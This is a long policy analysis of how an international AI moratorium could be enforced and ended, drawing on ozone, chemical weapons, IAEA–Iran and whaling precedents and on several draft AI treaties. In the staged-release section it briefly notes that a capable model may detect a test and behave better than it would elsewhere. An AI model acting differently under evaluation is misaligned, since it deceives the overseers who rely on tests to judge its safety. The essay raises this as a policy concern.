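The hardest early case under the Montreal Protocol came in 1995, when Russia and four other former communist countries announced that they would probably miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. Over Russia's objection, the plenary restricted Russian exports and made international aid conditional on proper data. Russia supplied the data, ten donor governments pledged about $19 million towards closing its factories, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. Many later cases also went from a missed deadline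 to a plan and then a late return to compliance. Worldwide, the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls.

However, the system depends on honest reports. In May 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, which foam makers once used widely, had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level. The parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity and a willing government solved the problem within about a year of its discovery, but scientists outside the compliance procedure had to discover it, and that took six years.

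An AI board could use the same approach with a small country that lacked the staff to register its chips, but it would have little to offer a rich government that was deliberately hiding a training run. The power to stop supplies would transfer better, because a country cut off from new AI chips would have very few other places to get them.

### Naming the culprit and suspending votes

Until 2018 the OPCW's own inspectors could report that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team identified culprits from 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Britain then asked the OPCW's plenary to give the secretariat the power to identify culprits. The plenary agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 71 needed to pass. By early 2023 the secretariat's new team had attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force.

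The parties had restored a power that Russia had blocked at the Security Council, and Russia could not veto the findings. The consequences for Syria were modest. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three of the attacks. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the plenary voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. It was the first time the OPCW had done this to a member.

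Syria remained in the convention, with all its duties, and continued to deny the allegations. Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His government had been fighting for survival and had little use for a vote in The Hague. The United States or China would care much more about having a vote on AI limits, but losing that right might drive either country out of the treaty.

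### Referral to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who detect a breach are to report it to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it at once, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state fails to comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The plenary can suspend the membership rights of a persistent violator.

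These penalties made sense in 1956, when the founders expected many states to depend on the agency for nuclear material. They have achieved little since. In June 1994 the Board stopped most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. In 2007 the Board suspended 22 aid projects with Iran, which continued to enrich uranium.

Referral is therefore the Board's most serious power. The Statute sets no deadline for it, and *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* says the last three steps of the procedure can happen together or in sequence. The Board has twice found Iran in breach and then waited, leaving the report to a separate vote.

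| Date | Board's decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds a breach | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds a breach | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 20 November 2025 | Demands compliance and information | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

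Only Venezuela opposed the 2005 finding, according to Kerr in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The resolution set no date for referring the case to the Security Council. *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains that the Board held back in September and November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. The delay also helped to win over Russia and China. They voted for the referral after the Western governments agreed that the Security Council would wait until March to act, Kerr writes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

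Iran retaliated the next day. It stopped observing the additional protocol, which had let inspectors visit undeclared places, and the agency had to remove cameras and seals that Iran's basic agreement did not require. But in July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and it imposed sanctions that December, with three more rounds by 2010. Iran was about to test groups of 10 and 20 centrifuges when the Board referred the case, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The sanctions did not stop the programme, though they helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal that limited it.

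The 2025 finding was about uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Questions about the traces had been open for more than six years, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran answered the vote by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. When the Board demanded compliance in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

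A new war began in February 2026. In June the Board again demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It reported Iran to the Council in September, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. In 2005–06 the same step took a little over four months.

By then Russia and China had changed sides and joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Because both can veto a resolution, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the Security Council unlikely. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, was able to ask for access at a council meeting in October, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported, but in November his inspectors were still shut out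 of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

The IAEA now knows less about Iran's nuclear material than it did before the finding. It estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing started, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

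War did most of the damage, and Israel had prepared its attack well before the finding, so it would be unfair to blame the finding for all this. The Board also issued a formal verdict even though two permanent members of the Security Council voted against it, which the Council itself could not have done. Every government could use that verdict in its own dealings with Iran. But the veto stopped it from leading to new UN measures, whereas Russian and Chinese support had made UN measures possible in 2006.

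### Snapback: turning the veto round

The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, and the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal foresaw that Russia or China might use a veto to protect Iran. The resolution that endorsed the deal therefore included a procedure that diplomats called "snapback". If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That vote also needed nine members in favour and no veto, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

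The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the US had left the Iran nuclear deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

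Applying the sanctions has been harder. Russia and China reject the procedure as unlawful, and Russia told the Council that the resolution containing it had expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that, the day after the Board's referral in September 2026, the two countries also opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions.

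A week later, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. The veto ended the panel before it had started work. Snapback had authorised the panel a year earlier and the UN secretary-general had proposed members, but the Council never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France may now help set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as several governments did after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024.

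Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but Russia and China could obstruct every later step that needed a new decision. A treaty that used snapback for AI should also make the staff, budget and reporting duties return automatically. Another way around the problem is to act through a body where no state has a veto, as the IAEA's Board did in November 2025. A majority asked the agency to resume regular reports on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions, a plan set out in the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025). The agency still had little to report, however, because it lacked access.

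Under a moratorium, a violator could automatically lose its supply of new chips. If the board found a breach by majority vote, deliveries to the violator would stop after 30 days unless a majority voted to continue them. On a board of 15 with everyone voting, the violator would need eight votes to keep its supply, instead of one ally's veto. On a council of two that decides by consensus, the same rule would let either power cut off the other at any time by refusing to renew deliveries. The rule therefore works only if someone other than the accuser has first established the facts.

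Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it was aimed at Iran and would expire in ten years. Russia, China and the United States have not accepted anything like it for themselves.

### The coalition draft's ladder

In the coalition draft, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, the director-general and the council. The suspected party must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved its ten-day limit, but they think even five days may be too long. If the explanation does not satisfy the accusing party, that party can ask the council for help, which may include closed technical sessions or a challenge inspection.

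If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The hardware order is the most useful because a site without chips cannot train anything, while sanctions hurt a whole economy and may take years to change a government's policy. Most parties would find the order hard to resist, since their large clusters would already be in monitored buildings and the two powers would control much of the supply of replacement chips.

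As with inspections, the United States and China can each veto findings against themselves or friendly states. Scher and colleagues compare these powers to those of the OPCW's Executive Council, but the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the power to recommend collective measures to the plenary, where no state has a veto. The coalition draft instead gives that power to a body where the most likely major violators can veto its use.

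Parties do not need the council's approval to take protective actions, which can include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party may act on its own judgement against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, if there is "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence that breaks the rules. By contrast, the council can order an extra inspector only if both its members agree.

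The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex or permanently occupy territory. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards and can punish one that was unnecessary or badly aimed, but the United States and China could each veto a verdict on its own strikes.

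### The case for letting states act alone

The main argument for short deadlines is that a hidden site can exceed the compute limit quickly. In the 454 days between the IAEA Board's latest finding on Iran and its referral, a site with 1,000 H100 chips could perform about 39 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even under the coalition draft's timetable, if the accuser waits five days for an explanation and inspectors enter a day later, a 12-day run that began on the day of the complaint will be half complete. Scher and colleagues hope the draft's deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before they strike.

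They also argue that a threat deters better when everyone knows about it in advance. In their view, states will do what they think their security requires whatever a treaty says, so the treaty should state when force is acceptable. This will persuade someone who believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, because the damage from a mistaken air strike, however terrible, would be limited by comparison.

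### The case against

The objection is that the attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, whether the danger is imminent and whether milder measures have failed. It may also gain from a strike, because destroying a rival's data centre removes a competitor's equipment as well as a possible threat.

Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence. Each reserved the right to act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the arrangements that the treaty protected. This limit was much like the one in the coalition draft, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there.

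The risk of error also grows with the number of states that may act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten states could strike a suspicious but harmless data centre, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will make that mistake. If three had to agree before anyone attacked, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to about 1 per cent. Few real violations would be missed, because if each state recognised a real project 70 per cent of the time, at least three of the ten would do so in more than 99 per cent of cases. Intelligence services share sources and therefore mistakes, as they did over Iraq in 2003, so the true gain would be smaller, but it would still justify a delay of perhaps a day.

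The draft is also hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers read this as also covering an attack that is about to happen. But a training run is not an attack, and its operators may intend no harm. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

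Scher and colleagues could reply that defence will be impossible by the time a superintelligence does something resembling an armed attack. If they are right, that is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't alter what the Charter permits now. The parties can't change that through their own agreement either, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A party might validly agree in advance to let others seize its illegal chips, but a state outside the agreement has given no such consent.

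Force can also leave inspectors unable to tell whether it worked. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, which no resolution had managed to do. But inspectors could no longer account for the uranium, and Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. In AI, the equivalent of the missing uranium would be a trained model, which is much easier to copy and hide. A strike might stop a training run in progress, but once the run is finished, a strike could destroy every chip in the building and still leave the model intact on a disk somewhere else.

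A safer version would let a state act alone only with measures that others can reverse, such as stopping a shipment of chips. Destroying a site would need the agreement of at least two other parties, plus a vote within 48 hours by a wider board, with neither the attacker nor the target taking part. A state in a real hurry might still attack first and explain later, but at least other states would not have promised in advance not to respond.

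### What would work against the United States and China?

Most of these tools would fail against the two leading AI powers. Neither needs technical help, and each can veto any Security Council action on a referral. A strike on either one's territory could start a nuclear war, so the threat of one would be hard to believe except in the most extreme case.

Trade restrictions would have some effect, since both countries rely on foreign factories or equipment for their chips. But cutting off supply would not affect the chips a violator already has. It would weaken the violator over several years, while the forbidden training run might take weeks.

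A stronger response is for other parties to suspend their own obligations, which general treaty law can allow after a serious breach. If China cheated, the United States could resume training, and knowing this would give China a reason not to cheat. But resuming training would create a second dangerous project. A government that shared MIRI's view of the risk would be threatening to endanger itself, so its rival might doubt the threat.

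The parties could instead agree on penalties that tighten the moratorium. Each power might keep a fifth of its advanced chips in a third country, under the board's seals, where they could still run permitted services over the network. If a majority of the board found a breach, the violator would lose those chips. Its Security Council veto would not help, because the chips would already be outside its control. Both powers would be reluctant to hand over the chips, and the host would need courage to keep them after a breach. But unlike most penalties, this one would not depend on the violator's cooperation after the finding.

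No penalty will deter a leader who expects superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy. Scher and colleagues have such people in mind when they say that deterrence must work on those who wrongly see superintelligence as a benefit. Against them, the board would do better to lengthen the breakout time, the time between openly breaking the rules and obtaining a dangerous system. At the rates above, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, while 10,000 would need almost four months. If the treaty capped each site at 10,000 chips and restricted the links between sites, a government that expelled the inspectors would still need months, during which the other power could see what was happening and respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories would extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose not to propose it because the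 world would also lose the safe uses of AI.

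## Who decides when the moratorium ends?

Inspections and penalties end when the AI moratorium does, so a government that dislikes them has a strong interest in how it ends. The whaling moratorium is the fullest precedent, because a commission of governments has run it for about forty years and argued over ending it for most of that time.

### How a pause in whaling became permanent

In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 members, refused because it preferred to regulate each species and stock separately, according to the guest editorial *Whither Whaling?*. By 1982 only eight countries still had whaling industries, and 37 members attended the commission's meeting. On 23 July they voted 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero, according to EBSCO's *International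 Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the members voting yes or no, so the proposal needed 24 votes.

The whaling moratorium set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season "and thereafter". Members also promised to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider" other limits. Spain called the decision "just a temporary interruption", and Britain had said a year earlier that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, collected these statements to show that delegates had not voted for a permanent ban. He worked at a Japanese government fisheries institute, so he had a side in the dispute, but the quotations support him on this point. He goes too far when he reads the text as requiring new limits, since members promised only to consider them. If they didn't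 agree on new limits, the limit stayed at zero.

The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a formula for safe catches, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. The formula uses records of past catches and surveys of the whales that remain. It allows smaller catches when the surveys are less certain, and none from a stock below 54 per cent of its original size. The scientists tested it on false catch records and poor surveys in computer simulations of a hundred years of whaling. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

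Members accepted the formula a year later, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) ruled out using it until they had also agreed on a full scheme of inspection and observation. This condition was reasonable because a safe limit is of little use if whalers can secretly exceed it, and the same resolution noted that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including protected blue and humpback whales.

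The list of conditions then grew. By 2001 members were discussing DNA registers of dead whales, the tracking of ships and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package that would have ended the zero limit on a fixed date and, for perhaps the first five years, allowed whaling only in each country's own waters. Critics wanted stronger rules on animal welfare and research whaling, and complained that the package left out whale sanctuaries. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the formal talks stopped. In *Dealing in whales*, the marine biologist Sidney Holt wrote that the formula remained unused "for essentially political reasons". Holt had campaigned for the moratorium, so his agreement with the whalers on this point carries some weight.

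Members no longer agreed on whether to allow whaling. Governments that opposed all whaling had no reason to finish an inspection scheme that would let it resume, and the moratorium stayed in place as long as the talks continued. The whaling countries also prolonged the talks by resisting outside checks on their markets and research permits.

### The votes that could not end it

Both camps recruited new members for their votes. Environmental groups encouraged governments without whaling fleets to join, and membership rose from 23 in 1979 to 41 by 1985, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. Japan later found allies among small island and African states. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, said openly that Japan used development aid to win support. Since 2011 members have had to pay their dues from a government bank account, a rule meant to stop others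 from paying for them. The commission now has 88 members, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026).

Recruiting new members gave the pro-whaling side a majority once, in June 2006. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium "no longer necessary". But a declaration needs only a simple majority and does not change catch limits. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume whaling of abundant species. According to One Green Planet, the proposal lost by 27 votes to 41, and it would have needed 51 of those 68 votes to pass.

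The table applies three rules to the same votes.

| Vote | For the whaling side | Against | Halt continues unless three-quarters lift it (the actual rule) | Simple majority decides | Halt ends unless three-quarters renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, Japan's proposal to lift the halt | 23 | 29 | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| 2006, declaration | 33 | 32 | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| 2018, Japan's proposal | 27 | 41 | Continues | Continues | Ends |

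Governments would have voted and recruited differently under other rules, so the last two columns are only a rough guide. Still, the scientific advice was the same whichever rule applied, and changing the rule alone could reverse the result. The three-quarters requirement has also blocked a proposal from the other side. In 2024 members voted 40 to 14 for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. The proposal failed with 74 per cent of the vote, and would have passed if one opponent had abstained.

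### Objections, permits and Japan's departure

Countries that could not lift the whaling moratorium found ways around it. Norway, exempt because of its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, catching 157 minke whales, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it.

Japan also objected at first, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then relied on Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales for research and sell the meat. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It noted that Japan had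 killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them. Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic for one season, then began a new programme with a quota of 333 a year.

A compromise in 2010 came close to ending the dispute. The commission would have permitted and supervised some whaling for ten years, and Norway and Japan would have accepted substantially lower catches. Morishita blames its failure on campaigners and newspapers that presented it as the end of the moratorium, although the clause setting catch limits at zero would have remained. Opponents had a better reason than he acknowledges, because temporary permission might have been as hard to end as the temporary ban.

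Three months after the 2018 vote, Japan announced that it was leaving the commission. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019, the day after its departure took effect, and gave up Antarctic whaling. Its first quota was 227 whales for the rest of that year, compared with about 640 a year under its last research programmes. It calculated the quota with the formula that the commission had accepted in 1994 but never applied.

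The whaling moratorium nevertheless protected whales fairly well. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). That is a little over 1,100 a year, compared with the more than 60,000 that whalers killed each year in the early 1960s. The commission could tolerate three exceptions because killing a whale off Norway does not undo the protection of whales elsewhere, but a single exemption could defeat an AI moratorium.

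### Scientific advice on a fixed cycle

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of substitutes. The panels report on the options, but the parties decide whether to change the controls. In 1991 the panels found that the ozone layer was thinning over populated regions even in spring and summer, and that industry could replace CFCs sooner than expected. The parties moved up the CFC phase-out the following year.

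The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a goal, and their technology panel could show them that reaching it was becoming cheaper. The International Whaling Commission also had good scientific advice, from scientists who met every year, but its members did not agree on a goal. The ozone panels had an easier task than an AI panel would have, because nobody was waiting to resume making CFCs and the panels never had to say when that would be safe.

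An AI moratorium could still copy the schedule. If experts have to report every two years and the board has to vote within three months, no government can keep the question off the agenda. The whaling commission promised only one assessment by a certain date, and the text included no procedure for resolving disagreement among members afterwards. Under a schedule, a hostile majority could still reject the experts' advice, but it would have to do so in public.

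### What the AI proposals say about ending a halt

The best-known conditions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition that governments would not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not name anyone to judge whether these conditions are met, and governments could keep the ban even after they are.

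The conditions would need numerical thresholds before a board could apply them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so the other 62 per cent presumably saw a smaller chance. If consensus means that most experts put the risk below 10 per cent, the condition was arguably already met when it was written, but the halt could last for decades if nine in ten experts must put the risk below 1 per cent.

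Public support is easier to measure, but a treaty would have to specify whose support counts. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling for the statement's organisers in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent preferred the status quo. A board could repeat such polls, though people in some countries cannot safely tell a pollster that they disagree with their government.

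PauseAI would instead base the decision on how many governments support or oppose it. Its 2024 proposal did not include a veto, and in 2025 it proposed a treaty-making process that no single country could block. Under its April 2026 text, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the system's instructions or values.

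This addresses a real concern, because a technically safe system might still serve only the country that built it. But PauseAI does not define "sufficiently large". If a third of the UN's 193 members were enough, the 65 least populous could block a deployment even though they have only about 1 per cent of the world's people. Some might do so to get a share of the profits. A rule that counted both countries and population would make that harder but give India and China much more influence.

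Miotti gives the decision to his proposed agency, which "may" lift the cap if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Because the agency would also do the research on control, it would be judging its own work. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence separately, so that ban would remain after the cap was lifted, and the agency has no stated power to end it.

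*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is unusually clear because anyone can check whether the agency exists. However, meeting it would show only that the agency is ready to review models, not that the models are safe. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the agency, and supporters could end it by creating a weak one. The bill's separate ban on superintelligence has no stated end.

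### Ending a halt under MIRI's drafts

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would need several years of success and general agreement that its methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. World leaders might also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. The list of conditions could therefore grow, as the whaling commission's did, and leaders may never agree on a solution to unemployment.

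These conditions appear in the explanation of the draft, not in its articles. Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration, and no article provides for ending it. The United States and China could end it by amendment whenever they both wished, whether or not alignment research had succeeded. Either could also refuse indefinitely, and the other parties would have no vote.

The ISIA draft on If Anyone Builds It makes it much harder to formally end the moratorium. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the board recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Either way, a single government could keep the treaty in force even if all the others wanted to end it.

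But the board could get around this by raising the training threshold, which it can do by simple majority. If it set the limit at 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the size of the run Belfield expects in 2030, Article I would still ban superintelligence, but inspectors would have no practical limit to enforce. A party could argue that such a large increase changes the treaty's purpose and therefore needs an amendment, although the draft names no court to decide. The simplest fix is to cap how far the board can raise the threshold without the plenary's agreement.

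### Leaving instead of lifting

A state that loses every vote on ending the moratorium can still withdraw from the treaty, as Japan withdrew from the International Whaling Commission. Both of MIRI's drafts copy the usual arms control clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The drafts require twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

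North Korea exposed a weakness in withdrawal clauses. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that it had to give only one more day of notice, because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal almost ten years before with one day left. An AI treaty should state that a suspended notice lapses, so that a government has to give the full twelve months' notice again.

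The duty to give up or disable large chip clusters before leaving goes further than anything Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. It would make leaving nearly pointless for most countries. The rule is weaker for the United States and China, which run the council. If China gave notice, it would keep its seat during the notice year and could veto any finding that it had failed to disable its chips. After it left, the United States would be the council's only member, because the draft does not provide for a replacement.

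Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut them down, or every new chip could need a licence that several governments renew regularly. If one country left, the others could stop renewing the licences. Either barrier would deter withdrawal better than a promise to cooperate, but a hacker or hostile government could use the switches to shut down hospitals and banks that relied on permitted AI. Licences are safer because a mistaken refusal to renew one can be reversed.

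A barrier to leaving also affects who joins. A government that fears a permanent halt will accept stricter exit terms only if it sees a realistic way to end the halt as a member. Japan stayed for more than thirty years while it had research permits and some hope of winning a vote, and it left soon after losing that hope.

### Three designs for an ending

The parties could design the moratorium to expire unless they renew it, to continue until they lift it, or to end in stages as AI systems pass published tests.

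| Design | If the board cannot agree | Who gains from delay | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | The halt ends | The countries and companies closest to building the forbidden systems | Resuming too early |
| Continuation unless lifted | The halt goes on | Those who oppose advanced AI on principle, and countries that expect to fall behind after a restart | Keeping a halt that is no longer needed |
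| Staged release against tests | The limit stays at the last approved stage | Developers if a missed deadline counts as a pass, opponents if it counts as a failure | Trusting a test that misses the danger |

An expiry date makes a moratorium easier to join, since a sceptical government knows that it is not signing forever. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a form of expiry date, as it required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states used the deadline to obtain a promise of a nuclear test ban by 1996. But deadlines can pass without an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

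For AI, a known end date would also encourage companies to prepare. A company could buy chips, plan its largest training run and start it on the first legal day. If it expected its rivals to do the same, it would have little time for safety checks. The more valuable the forbidden system looked, the harder the leading country would find it to vote for renewal.

Continuing the moratorium by default avoids a sudden restart, but it gives governments that want a permanent ban no reason to agree on the conditions for ending it. It also makes seats that can block a decision more valuable. On a board of 15 where lifting the halt takes 11 votes, any five members could sell their support or withhold it indefinitely.

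In a staged release, the board could first raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, this would again allow training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were already public by 2025. Inspectors might then test the new models for about two years before the board considered 10²⁶. At that pace, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least four years from the first increase. However, danger may not rise smoothly with computation, so tests at one stage may reveal little about models at the next. A capable model may also detect a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

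The rule for missed deadlines needs as much care as the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed American framework in which a government centre must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them if it does not finish in time. It concluded that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Under the ISIA draft, permitted medium-sized runs similarly count as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although it can extend the period by giving notice. Approval by default is sensible for small decisions, but using it for the next stage of a release would reward anyone who could slow the testers down. A missing result should therefore count as a failure at that stage, and the treaty should guarantee the testers' budget.

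The board could combine the designs by keeping the halt as the default and putting an expiry date on each relaxation. A limit raised to 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would return to 10²⁴ after two years unless 11 members voted to renew it. Deadlock would restore the stricter limit, so supporters of the higher one would have to persuade the others every two years that nothing had gone wrong. Restoring the lower limit would stop further training above it, but would not remove the models that developers had already trained.

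### Permanent bans and early releases

Some critics fear that the people who apply the conditions for ending a moratorium would never accept that they had been met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the risks of superintelligence a serious subject, said in 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. The history of the whaling moratorium gives this fear some support. Delegates who had sincerely promised a temporary halt were replaced by others who wanted a permanent one, and the voting rule let the new delegates prevail without winning an argument about whale numbers.

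Some advocates of a halt do not rule out a permanent one. PauseAI wants no superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control, and in earlier proposals it said that training should never resume if the problem proves unsolvable. This follows from their view of the danger, but a government that expects large benefits from AI could reasonably want to know in advance what evidence would change their minds.

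One answer is to let AI development continue unless safety institutes object, as the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would do. Nobody would then have to prove that a halt should end before AI could advance. Scher and colleagues counter that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so the institutes might object only after a company had trained it.

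Other critics doubt that a halt would last long enough for its ending to matter. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that knowledge spreads and governments cannot verify frontier capability, so they should control the most dangerous uses instead. Scher and colleagues accept part of this and expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A halt could therefore end because inspectors had lost track of the chips, while alignment was no closer to being solved. At every review, the board should have to report how well verification is working, since members who see it failing would still have time to repair it.

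Those who fear the moratorium will end too early think the greatest pressure to end it will come from people who believe the problem is solved. Scher and colleagues would plan for a halt lasting decades, because five years might not be enough and leaders could still shorten a longer halt. They also reject the argument that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could quickly do the alignment research. Early systems might not be capable enough, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. A halt would allow a partial test of that argument, since researchers could keep using existing models for alignment research and others could check the results.

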